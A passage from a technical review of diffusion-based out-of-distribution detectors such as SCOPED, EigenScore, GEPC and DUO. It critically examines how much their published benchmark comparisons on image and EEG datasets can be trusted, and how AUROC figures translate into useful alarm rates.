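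### Slope and curvature

Barkley, Culbertson and Fridovich-Keil (2025), in *SCOPED*, avoid following a path. They compare the slope of the log-density at a point with its curvature:

$$T(x) = \frac{\|\nabla\log p(x)\|^2}{-\mathrm{tr}\,\nabla^2\log p(x)}.$$

For a standard normal distribution in $d$ dimensions, the gradient is $-x$ and the matrix of second derivatives is $-I$, whose negative trace is $d$. The ratio is therefore $\|x\|^2/d$. In 3,072 dimensions, the ratio for samples has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of about 0.026. The OOD data with variance 0.25 has a ratio near 0.25, which is 29 standard deviations below that mean.

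In this case, SCOPED is just a test of a vector's length, so it shares the blind spots of the length test for flows.

For other distributions, the numerator and denominator have the same average over ID data, by a classical identity. This doesn't guarantee that the ratio is near 1 for each ID input, which Barkley and colleagues only hypothesize. They fit a kernel density estimate $h$ to the ratios of ID images and use $-\log h(T(x))$ as the detection score, computing it at two noise levels and keeping the larger value.

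The trace would take a lot of computation to find exactly, so they estimate it as $v^\top J v$ for one random vector $v$. When the entries of $v$ are independent with mean 0 and variance 1, the average of $v^\top J v$ is the trace of $J$. Each noise level then takes one ordinary evaluation and one Jacobian-vector product, which requires about as much computation as another evaluation. The total is equivalent to about four evaluations.

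SCOPED also multiplies the ratio by the sign of the sum of the gradient's components. Barkley and colleagues say this resolves an ambiguity, but the ratio already has a definite sign. For a standard normal distribution, the extra factor would flip $T$ between about 1 and −1 at random. They justify the factor with AUROCs measured on OOD data. At the default noise levels, it raised the average from 0.870 to 0.892. It raised the AUROC for CelebA against CIFAR-10 from 0.602 to 0.924 but lowered the one for CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100 from 0.863 to 0.468, so a designer would need OOD data to decide whether to include it.

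Barkley and colleagues compare SCOPED with results that Heng and colleagues reported. MSMA, a 2020 method by Mahmood and colleagues, uses the length of the gradient at ten noise levels.

| ID data | OOD data | Diffusion likelihood | MSMA | DiffPath | SCOPED |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 0.091 | 0.957 | 0.910 | 0.814 |
| CIFAR-10 | CelebA | 0.574 | 1.000 | 0.897 | 0.940 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 0.521 | 0.615 | 0.590 | 0.477 |
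| SVHN | CIFAR-10 | 0.990 | 0.976 | 0.939 | 0.971 |
| SVHN | CelebA | 0.999 | 0.995 | 0.979 | 0.996 |
| SVHN | CIFAR-100 | 0.992 | 0.980 | 0.953 | 0.959 |
| CelebA | CIFAR-10 | 0.814 | 0.910 | 0.998 | 0.925 |
| CelebA | SVHN | 0.105 | 0.996 | 1.000 | 0.994 |
| CelebA | CIFAR-100 | 0.786 | 0.927 | 0.998 | 0.962 |
| Average | | 0.652 | 0.928 | 0.918 | 0.892 |

SCOPED and DiffPath use the same CelebA model and resize images the same way, so their results are directly comparable. SCOPED needs less compute but is slightly less accurate on average. The oldest and simplest of the three gradient-based methods has the highest average accuracy.

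Barkley and colleagues also applied SCOPED to records of simulated robots, each listing what the robot observed, what it did and what followed. SCOPED perfectly separated the records of robots trained to stand from those of robots trained to walk. But it also reached an AUROC of 1.000 when two robots had trained on the same task and differed only in the random seed, a difference few users would want a detector to flag.

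### Uncertainty about the clean image

EigenScore uses the posterior covariance, which describes how much the possible clean images differ from one another. Its largest eigenvalues $\lambda_1 \ge \lambda_2 \ge \dots$ are the variances along the most uncertain directions. At each noise level $t$, EigenScore adds up the largest three, averages over repeated draws of noise to get $m_t(x)$, and standardises the result with the ID mean $\mu_t$ and standard deviation $\tau_t$:

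$$s(x) = \sum_t \frac{m_t(x) - \mu_t}{\tau_t}.$$

To find the eigenvalues without computing the full matrix, Shoushtari and colleagues shift the noisy image slightly in some direction $v$ and then in the opposite direction, and compare the two outputs:

$$\frac{D(x_\sigma + cv) - D(x_\sigma - cv)}{2c} \approx \frac{\partial D}{\partial x_\sigma}\,v.$$

Repeating the calculation with the result as the next $v$ leads to the direction in which the output changes most. Javid and colleagues count 7,000 network evaluations per image.

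A small example shows why posterior uncertainty can work where reconstruction error fails. Suppose the ID data is always −1 or 1, with equal probability, and the OOD data is always 0. A perfect denoiser returns $\tanh(x_\sigma/\sigma^2)$, and the averages are:

| Noise $\sigma$ | Squared error, ID | Squared error, OOD | Posterior variance, ID | Posterior variance, OOD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.07 | 0.64 | 0.07 | 0.36 |
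| 1 | 0.45 | 0.39 | 0.45 | 0.61 |
| 2 | 0.80 | 0.17 | 0.80 | 0.83 |

With strong noise, a noisy value contains little information about which of the two ID values produced it, so the denoiser returns something near 0. Because 0 is the OOD value, the reconstruction error becomes lower for OOD data than for ID data. The posterior variance, however, is higher for OOD data at every noise level, because noisy values near 0 are the most ambiguous. Javid and colleagues prove a general version in which the ID data lies on two parallel sheets and the OOD data lies halfway between them.

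The advantage depends on where the OOD data lies. If the OOD value is always 5 instead of 0, then at $\sigma=1$ the posterior given a noisy value almost always puts nearly all its probability on 1, the nearer ID value. The posterior variance is only about 0.001, so EigenScore would rank this input as more normal than the ID data. But the squared error is about 16, so the input is easy to detect by reconstruction.

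If the ID data is normally distributed, the posterior covariance is the same for every input, so EigenScore can't detect OOD inputs. It would get an AUROC of 0.5 on the two bell curves, which reconstruction error ranks in the wrong order.

EigenScore should also avoid strong noise. As the noise grows, the posterior covariance approaches the covariance of the ID data, a limit given by Javid and colleagues. This limit is the same for every input, so it can't help detection. In the EigenScore paper, Shoushtari and colleagues mistakenly claim that all eigenvalues approach $\sigma^2$ instead. For a standard normal variable, for example, the posterior variance is $\sigma^2/(1+\sigma^2)$, which approaches 1.

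Shoushtari and colleagues report an average AUROC of 0.869 over twelve dataset pairs. They tuned the noise levels and the averaging method separately for each pair, using validation sets that included 500 OOD images. With the same settings for every pair, which is the fairer test of an unsupervised detector, the average was 0.834. The AUROC fell most on CIFAR-100 against CelebA, from 0.700 to 0.448.

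### Consistency under transformations

Group-Equivariant Posterior Consistency (GEPC), which Rouzoumka and colleagues proposed in 2026, tests how consistently a diffusion model treats an image and transformed copies of it. In its basic form, such a test compares denoising a transformed image with transforming the denoised one:

$$s(x) = \frac{1}{|G|}\sum_{g\in G}\|D(g\,x_\sigma) - g\,D(x_\sigma)\|^2,$$

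where $G$ is a set of transformations such as rotations and reflections. GEPC takes 16 evaluations, and in Javid and colleagues' experiments it averaged 0.784 over the same twelve pairs.

If the transformations leave the ID distribution unchanged and the denoiser is perfect, the two operations give the same result for every input, including OOD ones, and the basic test detects nothing. The test must therefore rely on asymmetries in the ID data, such as photographs being upright, or on errors that the network makes mostly on unfamiliar images.

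### Combining error and sensitivity

DUO combines reconstruction error with a measure of sensitivity inside the network. It shifts the noisy image by a small amount $\delta$ in 32 random directions $v_j$, and records how the activations $\phi$ of one intermediate layer respond:

$$r_j = \frac{\phi(x_\sigma + \delta v_j) - \phi(x_\sigma - \delta v_j)}{2\delta}.$$

The sensitivity is the sum of the three largest eigenvalues of $RR^\top$, where $R$ is the matrix with these responses as its rows. DUO averages this over three noise levels. That takes $3 \times 32 \times 2 = 192$ evaluations, and measuring the reconstruction error at five noise levels brings the total to 197.

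Javid and colleagues use an intermediate layer because later layers can hide the signal. With SVHN as the OOD data, the best intermediate layers were more sensitive on SVHN images than on ID images, while the final output was about as sensitive or less so. This may partly explain why EigenScore, which uses the output, does less well on SVHN.

After standardising the two measurements on ID images to get $z_R$ and $z_J$, DUO computes

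$$S(x) = \gamma\,z_R(x) + (1-\gamma)\,z_J(x).$$

The designer must choose a layer and a weight $\gamma$ without OOD data. DUO uses rotated or upside-down ID images as stand-ins for it. It picks the layer whose sensitivity best separates these from the originals, and the weight that would best detect them. For CIFAR-10 this gives $\gamma = 0.206$, so sensitivity counts for most of the score.

Using rotated images to select the layer and noise levels still assumes something about what OOD data looks like. Microscope and satellite images have no natural upright position, so rotated copies would be ordinary ID images and couldn't guide the selection. The choice of images also matters on the standard datasets. When Javid and colleagues used images from another OOD dataset instead, the average AUROC rose from 0.897 to 0.920.

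The two measurements often succeed on different pairs:

| ID data | OOD data | Reconstruction only | Sensitivity only | DUO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 0.148 | 0.988 | 0.986 |
| CIFAR-100 | SVHN | 0.122 | 0.899 | 0.839 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 0.601 | 0.861 | 0.876 |
| CIFAR-100 | CelebA | 0.697 | 0.501 | 0.544 |
| SVHN | CIFAR-10 | 0.993 | 0.861 | 0.995 |
| Average of 12 pairs | | 0.704 | 0.856 | 0.897 |

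Combining them helps on average, though it can also do harm. On CIFAR-100 against SVHN, the misleading reconstruction error lowers the AUROC by 0.06.

### How large are the gains?

Barkley and colleagues' comparison builds on the experiments of Heng and colleagues. Javid and colleagues follow the protocol of Shoushtari and colleagues, and these two papers give identical figures for eight baselines. The same methods perform very differently in the two sets of experiments:

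| Method | ID data | OOD data | Barkley and colleagues | Javid and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion likelihood | CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 0.091 | 0.545 |
| DDPM-OOD | CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 0.390 | 0.944 |
| DiffPath | CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 0.910 | 0.729 |
| DoSE | CIFAR-10 | CelebA | 0.995 | 0.456 |

These discrepancies are larger than the improvements the papers claim. They may come from differences in the diffusion models, the implementations or how images were resized. Whatever the cause, we would learn very little by comparing one detector's figure from the first set with another's from the second.

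The results and running times for the second set follow. Javid and colleagues measured the times for single images on an A100 graphics card.

| Detector | Network evaluations | Seconds per image | CIFAR-10 / SVHN | CIFAR-10 / CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-100 / CIFAR-10 | Average of 12 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SCOPED | about 4 | not reported | 0.658 | 0.553 | 0.446 | 0.756 |
| LMD | 10,000 | 190.85 | 0.821 | 0.601 | 0.569 | 0.771 |
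| DiffPath | 10 | 0.29 | 0.729 | 0.554 | 0.475 | 0.784 |
| GEPC | 16 | 0.15 | 0.750 | 0.582 | 0.427 | 0.784 |
| DDPM-OOD | 350 | 3.62 | 0.944 | 0.618 | 0.462 | 0.817 |
| EigenScore | 7,000 | 9.48 | 0.810 | 0.880 | 0.642 | 0.838 |
| DUO | 197 | 0.28 | 0.986 | 0.876 | 0.657 | 0.897 |

DUO is about as fast as DiffPath because its many evaluations are independent and can run in parallel. Its average AUROC is 0.059 higher than EigenScore's, and about two thirds of that gain comes from the three pairs with SVHN as the OOD data. DDPM-OOD already did well on those pairs, with AUROCs of 0.992 for CelebA, 0.944 for CIFAR-10 and 0.870 for CIFAR-100, where DUO's was 0.839. DUO's main advantage is therefore that it avoids the bad results each earlier detector has on some pairs, although its AUROC of 0.544 on CIFAR-100 against CelebA is barely better than chance.

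DUO's advantage was larger on bigger images. With 256-by-256 photographs of human faces as the ID data and animal faces as the OOD data, its AUROC was 0.999, compared with 0.818 for GEPC and 0.532 for EigenScore. On simulated robots, DUO did well when the ID and OOD behaviour differed greatly, but its AUROC was close to chance, at 0.513 to 0.579, when the ID data was the full training history of a half-trained robot and the OOD data came from that robot's final behaviour. The training history includes similar behaviour, so the poor result depends partly on what should count as OOD.

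The most interesting results are with CIFAR-10 as the ID data and CIFAR-100 as the OOD data, where EigenScore and DUO both reach an AUROC of about 0.88, far above the detectors built on flow and VAE statistics. The difference between EigenScore and DUO isn't meaningful, because each test used only 500 ID and 500 OOD images, which gives an AUROC of this size a standard error of about 0.01. Neither detector uses class labels or images from outside the ID dataset, yet they perform about as well as the smallest DINOv3 encoder, which did learn from outside images. But with the datasets swapped, both detectors' AUROCs fall to about 0.65. CIFAR-100 covers ten times as many kinds of object, so an unfamiliar photograph is more likely to resemble something in the training data.

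## How far can the published comparisons be trusted?

Published comparisons are fairly good evidence when one group of researchers ran all the detectors on the same images, but weak evidence when the figures come from different papers. Across papers, one detector has scored anywhere from 0.33 to 1.00 on the same pair of datasets. Even within a single study, the detectors' ranking depends on how the researchers resized the images and which dataset pairs they averaged over.

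In the usual protocol, every test image from the training dataset counts as ID, and every test image from a second dataset, resized to match, counts as OOD. Any difference between the datasets can help the detector, including a different camera or different software used to prepare the files.

Sampling error is the smallest problem with these comparisons. Bomatter and colleagues used 10,000 test images from CIFAR-10 and 26,032 from SVHN, and their 95% interval for Signal in the Noise is 0.943 to 0.949. Javid and colleagues used 500 images of each kind, which gives a detector near chance a standard error of about 0.018. Neither figure includes the variation from retraining the model.

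### Traces of resizing

CIFAR-10 images are 32 by 32 pixels, while CelebA photographs are larger. Researchers can enlarge the CIFAR-10 images or shrink the CelebA ones, and this choice can determine the result. According to Bomatter and colleagues, Heng and colleagues reported that DiffPath's AUROC on this pair was 0.999 when they enlarged the small images and 0.502 when they shrank the large ones.

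Enlarging an image fills in new pixels from the old ones and adds no detail, so the result is blurry. A detector that measured only sharpness could then separate enlarged CIFAR-10 images from CelebA almost perfectly. Bomatter and colleagues therefore always shrink the larger images.

Shrinking the images doesn't always reduce DiffPath to chance. Javid and colleagues also used 32 by 32 pixel images and got 0.885 on this pair, but they ran DiffPath with a diffusion model trained on CelebA, the OOD dataset here.

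Shrinking images may also leave traces that affect a detector's scores. In Javid and colleagues' tests with CIFAR-10 as ID data, DiffPath scored 0.554 on CIFAR-100 but 0.993 on TinyImageNet, another collection of photographs of objects, whose originals are 64 by 64 pixels. It scored 0.618 on LSUN and 0.911 on iSUN, though both contain photographs of scenes. Javid and colleagues suggest that DiffPath's statistic happens to suit the TinyImageNet shift, but differences in how people prepared the files would explain both results at least as well. One could test this by taking new photographs of CIFAR-10's ten kinds of object, shrinking them with the same software as the OOD images, and seeing whether the detector flags them.

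### Which pairs a paper reports

CIFAR-10 against SVHN is the best-known failure of the likelihood, so most proposed corrections report it. A correction designed for that pair makes simple images look more suspicious, which can backfire when the OOD images are the more complex ones. Bomatter and colleagues ran two older corrections on all six pairings of three datasets, using their continuous flow:

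| ID data | OOD data | Likelihood | Complexity | WAIC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 0.105 | 0.782 | 0.332 |
| CIFAR-10 | CelebA | 0.496 | 0.615 | 0.450 |
| SVHN | CIFAR-10 | 0.980 | 0.729 | 0.745 |
| SVHN | CelebA | 0.999 | 0.884 | 0.736 |
| CelebA | CIFAR-10 | 0.728 | 0.224 | 0.609 |
| CelebA | SVHN | 0.179 | 0.077 | 0.449 |

A paper that reported only the first row would show a large gain for both corrections. Over all six rows, each correction averages 0.55, compared with 0.58 for the plain likelihood.

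House numbers are easy to compress, so subtracting complexity should have made them easier to detect, but in the last row the AUROC fell. Kim and Yoon applied the same correction to the same pair, also with PNG as the compressor, but used a residual flow and got 0.800. The two groups may have cropped or shrunk the faces differently.

### One detector, several results

The discrepancies extend to most of the older detectors. These are AUROCs for CIFAR-10 against SVHN:

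| Detector | Earlier papers, using Glow | Javid and colleagues | Bomatter and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typicality | 0.870 | 0.714 | 0.790 |
| DoSE | 0.973 | 0.752 | 0.802 |
| WAIC | 1.000 | 0.760 | 0.332 |
| Complexity | 0.950 | 0.540 | 0.782 |

Some of the gaps can be explained. The 0.950 for complexity came from the FLIF compressor. With PNG, Serrà and colleagues got 0.787, almost the same as Bomatter and colleagues' 0.782, although the generative models were quite different. For WAIC, Bomatter and colleagues plotted how much the five models in their ensemble disagreed about each image, and the values for ID and OOD images overlapped heavily. WAIC relies on the models disagreeing more about OOD images, so it had little signal for telling them apart.

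Javid and colleagues' likelihood baseline looks unreliable. Other researchers find that a diffusion model's likelihood gets SVHN badly wrong when the model is trained on CIFAR-10, but is almost perfect when the datasets are swapped. Javid and colleagues report AUROCs of 0.545 and 0.635, which would mean the likelihood carried little information in either direction. Their complexity correction changes the AUROC by at most 0.020 on their twelve pairs, even though compressed size alone separates house numbers from photographs well. The complexity term may have had almost no weight in their total, for example because of mismatched units. Whatever the reason, this baseline's low average is poor evidence against complexity correction.

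A later paper that copies such a figure also copies the problem. The eight baselines this study shares with Shoushtari and colleagues are therefore not independent confirmation.

### Settings chosen with OOD data in view

Javid and colleagues also measured how much tuning a detector on OOD images improves its results. For one version of DUO, they chose the layer and noise levels using a validation set from CelebA, or from CIFAR-10 when CelebA was the ID dataset. The average AUROC over twelve pairs rose from 0.897 to 0.920.

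The whole gain comes from the four pairs in which the validation images and the OOD test images came from the same dataset. Those pairs improved by about 0.07 on average, with CIFAR-100 against CelebA rising from 0.544 to 0.769. The other eight pairs got worse by 0.002 on average. Tuning on one kind of OOD data therefore inflated the results for that kind but did not help with other kinds, which are what a user would face when unexpected inputs arrive.

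Researchers can also tune a method less formally. DUO's average would fall from 0.897 to 0.862 if it summed all 32 eigenvalues of its sensitivity matrix instead of the largest three. Javid and colleagues state that they tuned nothing on OOD data, but readers of any paper in this field have difficulty telling whether a fixed setting was a lucky guess or the best of several that were tried. The same doubt applies to Cook and colleagues' single epoch of training and to the sign factor in SCOPED.

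### A test on brain recordings

Nearly all the evidence so far comes from the same few image collections. In *OOD Detection for EEG-based Machine Learning in High-Risk Environments*, Bomatter and Gouk (2026) tested several of the detectors on electroencephalography (EEG) data, which are recordings of the brain's electrical activity from electrodes on the scalp.

The researchers used two hospital datasets. TUAB has recordings from more than 2,300 people, which neurologists labelled as normal or abnormal. CAUEEG has recordings from 1,122 people, whom neurologists diagnosed as normal or as having mild cognitive impairment or dementia. The researchers cut the recordings into two-second segments from 19 channels, sampled 100 times per second. Each segment has 3,800 values, close to the 3,072 in a 32×32 colour image. They trained a continuous flow on the segments without using the labels.

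For OOD data, they altered the test segments in five ways, at three settings each:

- Resampling the signal at a higher rate, so that a model expecting 100 measurements per second sees slower, smoother waves.
- Shuffling the order of some or all channels, as if someone had plugged the electrodes into the wrong sockets.
- Changing the reference electrodes against which the voltages are measured.
- Weakening the low frequencies.
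- Weakening the high frequencies.

This design avoids the problem of datasets that differ in unintended ways, because each OOD segment is an altered copy of an ID segment. It also lets the researchers control how large the change is. Here are some of the AUROCs on TUAB, with averages over all 15 conditions for both datasets:

| Alteration | Likelihood | Typicality | DoSE | Signal in the Noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
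| Resampled at 200 per second | 0.143 | 0.816 | 0.826 | 0.989 |
| Two channels swapped | 0.607 | 0.521 | 0.543 | 0.754 |
| All channels shuffled | 0.823 | 0.726 | 0.748 | 0.942 |
| Single reference electrode | 0.950 | 0.937 | 0.987 | 0.998 |
| Weakened below 2 Hz | 0.475 | 0.504 | 0.503 | 0.604 |
| Weakened below 8 Hz | 0.367 | 0.546 | 0.544 | 0.872 |
| Weakened above 15 Hz | 0.016 | 0.975 | 0.974 | 0.990 |
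| Average, TUAB | 0.522 | 0.693 | 0.709 | 0.903 |
| Average, CAUEEG | 0.507 | 0.742 | 0.836 | 0.911 |

Likelihood inversion also occurs with EEG recordings. Removing the high frequencies makes recordings smoother, and at the strongest setting on TUAB, a randomly chosen altered segment has a higher likelihood than a randomly chosen unaltered one about 98% of the time. The TUAB segments with the highest likelihoods were completely flat. More training data made the likelihood worse at detecting resampled recordings.

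The other three detectors rank in the same order as they do on images. Bomatter and Gouk also developed Signal in the Noise, with a colleague, so the benchmark is independent evidence for typicality and DoSE but not for their own method, which came first. The choice of alterations may also favour their method, because nine of the 15 conditions change the frequencies in the signal and one of the method's two statistics detects unusual frequencies in the latent vector. This would not as easily explain its good results on shuffled channels.

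Its lead on CAUEEG is also smaller than the paper's text suggests. Bomatter and Gouk mention that DoSE was narrowly better on changed references and on the strongest removal of high frequencies. In their results, DoSE also did better on two of the three levels of channel shuffling, so it was ahead in six of the 15 conditions.

They also ran the usual dataset-against-dataset test, but only as an exploration. When the flow was trained on TUAB and CAUEEG served as the OOD data, DoSE and Signal in the Noise both scored below 0.55. When the datasets were swapped, the two methods scored 0.703 and 0.740. The difference could mean that CAUEEG's recordings resemble a subset of TUAB's, in which case a good detector trained on TUAB should accept them.

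### Altered inputs and deliberate changes

Bomatter and colleagues tested Signal in the Noise on EEG data and corrupted CIFAR-10 images. These tests measure how well a detector notices altered ID data, but not whether it still recognises OOD data that has been altered.

In the experiment by Choi, Yoon and colleagues, the likelihood ratio's AUROC on CelebA rose from 0.010 to 0.870 as the faces got brighter. The researchers also tested a detector based on random network distillation, which trains a network to imitate one fixed random network on ID images and another on blurred or noisy copies. The detector flags inputs on which the trained network's output is far from that of the first fixed network. When the copies had random pixel values, its AUROC rose from 0.010 on the darkest faces to 0.950 on the brightest. The researchers tried four kinds of image corruption with both the likelihood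 ratio and this detector, and none of the eight combinations had an average AUROC above 0.56 over nine brightness levels. Their own gradient-based score averaged 0.883.

The researchers picked a fixed set of changes in advance, but an opponent could look for the change that works best. Zhang, Liu and colleagues came close to this when they defeated the typicality test by doubling the contrast of SVHN images. A detector's worst result over a fixed list of changes is therefore only an upper limit on how well it would do against someone free to choose any change. The researchers didn't search for the most damaging change in any of these experiments, so the results can't show that a detector is secure against attack.

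High sensitivity also has a drawback. Signal in the Noise detects JPEG compression with an AUROC of 0.97, but a user whose classifier handles compressed photographs well would count those detections as false alarms.

### From AUROC to useful alarms

AUROC doesn't depend on how common OOD inputs are, but the value of an alarm does. Suppose 1% of 10,000 inputs are OOD, and a detector catches 95% of them with 5% false alarms:

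| | Flagged | Accepted |
|---|---|---|
| 100 OOD inputs | 95 | 5 |
| 9,900 ID inputs | 495 | 9,405 |

Only 95 of the 590 alarms (16%) are correct. For half of alarms to be correct at the same detection rate, the false alarm rate would have to fall below 1%.

A detector that catches 95% of OOD inputs with 5% false alarms is very good by the standards of the field. If the detection scores of ID and OOD inputs follow bell curves of equal width, its AUROC is 0.99. The best diffusion detectors reached an AUROC of about 0.88 on CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100. Under the same assumption, a detector with that AUROC would catch only 51% of OOD inputs with 5% false alarms. To catch 95%, it would have to flag 49% of ID inputs.

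Two detectors that look equal in a table of AUROCs can also behave very differently. Suppose one gives 80% of OOD inputs higher scores than any ID input, while its scores for the remaining 20% are distributed like those of ID inputs. Its AUROC is $0.8 + 0.2 \times 0.5 = 0.90$, and with 1% false alarms it catches about 80% of OOD inputs. A detector with the same AUROC whose ID and OOD scores follow bell curves of equal width catches about 30%. Someone who can tolerate few false alarms should much prefer the first.

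### Thirteen detectors on the same pairs

Javid and colleagues make the broadest comparison within one study, pairing each of CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, SVHN and CelebA with the other three. Their comparison includes DiffPathV2, a later version of DiffPath. The last column averages over the six pairs that don't involve SVHN.

| Detector | Outside data reported | Computation per image | 12 pairs | 6 pairs without SVHN |
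|---|---|---|---|---|
| DUO | none | 197 network evaluations | 0.897 | 0.825 |
| EigenScore | none with default settings | 7,000 evaluations | 0.838 | 0.789 |
| DDPM-OOD | none | 350 evaluations | 0.817 | 0.678 |
| DiffPathV2 | model trained on CelebA | not reported | 0.810 | 0.731 |
| DiffPath | model trained on CelebA | 10 evaluations | 0.784 | 0.800 |
| GEPC | none | 16 evaluations | 0.784 | 0.732 |
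| LMD | none | 10,000 evaluations | 0.771 | 0.722 |
| SCOPED | none | about 4 evaluations | 0.756 | 0.741 |
| Typicality | none | one pass through Glow | 0.701 | 0.560 |
| WAIC | none | one pass per Glow in the ensemble | 0.698 | 0.523 |
| DoSE | none | one pass through Glow | 0.693 | 0.536 |
| Diffusion likelihood | none | not reported | 0.584 | 0.550 |
| Complexity | none | likelihood plus compression | 0.576 | 0.541 |

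Leaving out SVHN moves DDPM-OOD from third place to eighth and DiffPath from joint fifth to second. DiffPath's result should be read with caution, because its model was trained on CelebA, which appears in four of the six remaining pairs. The detectors built on Glow drop almost to chance, so nearly all their above-chance performance in this study comes from SVHN. DUO ranks first with or without SVHN, but its own developers ran the comparison, which includes the weak baselines discussed above.

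More computation doesn't reliably improve accuracy. LMD uses about 2,500 times as many evaluations as SCOPED, yet the two differ by less than 0.02 in both columns.

### Detectors that use class labels

Bomatter and Gouk also tested detectors that score inputs with a classifier trained on the diagnostic labels. On TUAB, the detector that uses the highest class probability averaged 0.523 over the 15 conditions. Three refinements, energy, ODIN and ASH, averaged between 0.514 and 0.547. The Mahalanobis distance to the nearest class mean did somewhat better, averaging 0.588, but it fell as low as 0.285 when the researchers removed low frequencies. All five detectors scored far below DoSE and Signal in the Noise, but the generative model trained for up to 20 times as many steps as the classifier.

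Labels can be a clear advantage on images. In Cook and colleagues' tests with ImageNet as ID data, ReAct was much better at detecting unfamiliar plants and animals than a flow on the same classifier's features. Bomatter and Gouk point out that image benchmarks mostly use new kinds of object as OOD data, and that many allow detectors to train on outside examples. A classifier may well become unsure when it sees a new kind of object, but it has less reason to when someone changes the sampling rate.

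Its uncertainty is still useful for finding mistakes. Bomatter and Gouk let a system decline to classify a TUAB segment if Signal in the Noise flagged it, if the classifier was too unsure, or in either case. They tested this on ordinary segments and on an equal mixture of ordinary and resampled ones:

| Rule for declining | Share answered, ordinary | Accuracy, ordinary | Share answered, mixture | Accuracy, mixture |
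|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 100% | 80.5% | 100% | 67.5% |
| Signal in the Noise | 98.5% | 80.8% | 49.5% | 80.7% |
| Classifier unsure | 88.1% | 83.8% | 89.2% | 69.3% |
| Either | 86.9% | 84.1% | 43.7% | 84.1% |

The first row implies an accuracy of about 54.5% on resampled segments, close to the 50% expected from guessing. Signal in the Noise let through about 0.5% of these segments. The unsure classifier let through about 90% of them, slightly more than the share of ordinary segments it let through.

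Half the inputs in that mixture are OOD, a share few users would encounter. If 1% were, the same figures give an accuracy of about 80.2% with no rule, 80.8% with Signal in the Noise and 83.5% with a rule based on the classifier's own uncertainty. The classifier-uncertainty rule would then prevent more mistakes overall, even though it hardly detects OOD data, but it would decline about 12% of inputs.

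Unfamiliar inputs don't always lead to errors. In a smaller experiment, Bomatter and Gouk trained a classifier on one person's recordings to tell whether that person was imagining moving the left or the right hand, then tested it on eight other people. Signal in the Noise ranked all eight as more suspicious than new recordings from the first person, but the classifier was more accurate on two of them than on those new recordings. The highest class probability correctly ranked those two as the least suspicious, but it ranked a person on whom the classifier did worse than chance as the third least suspicious.
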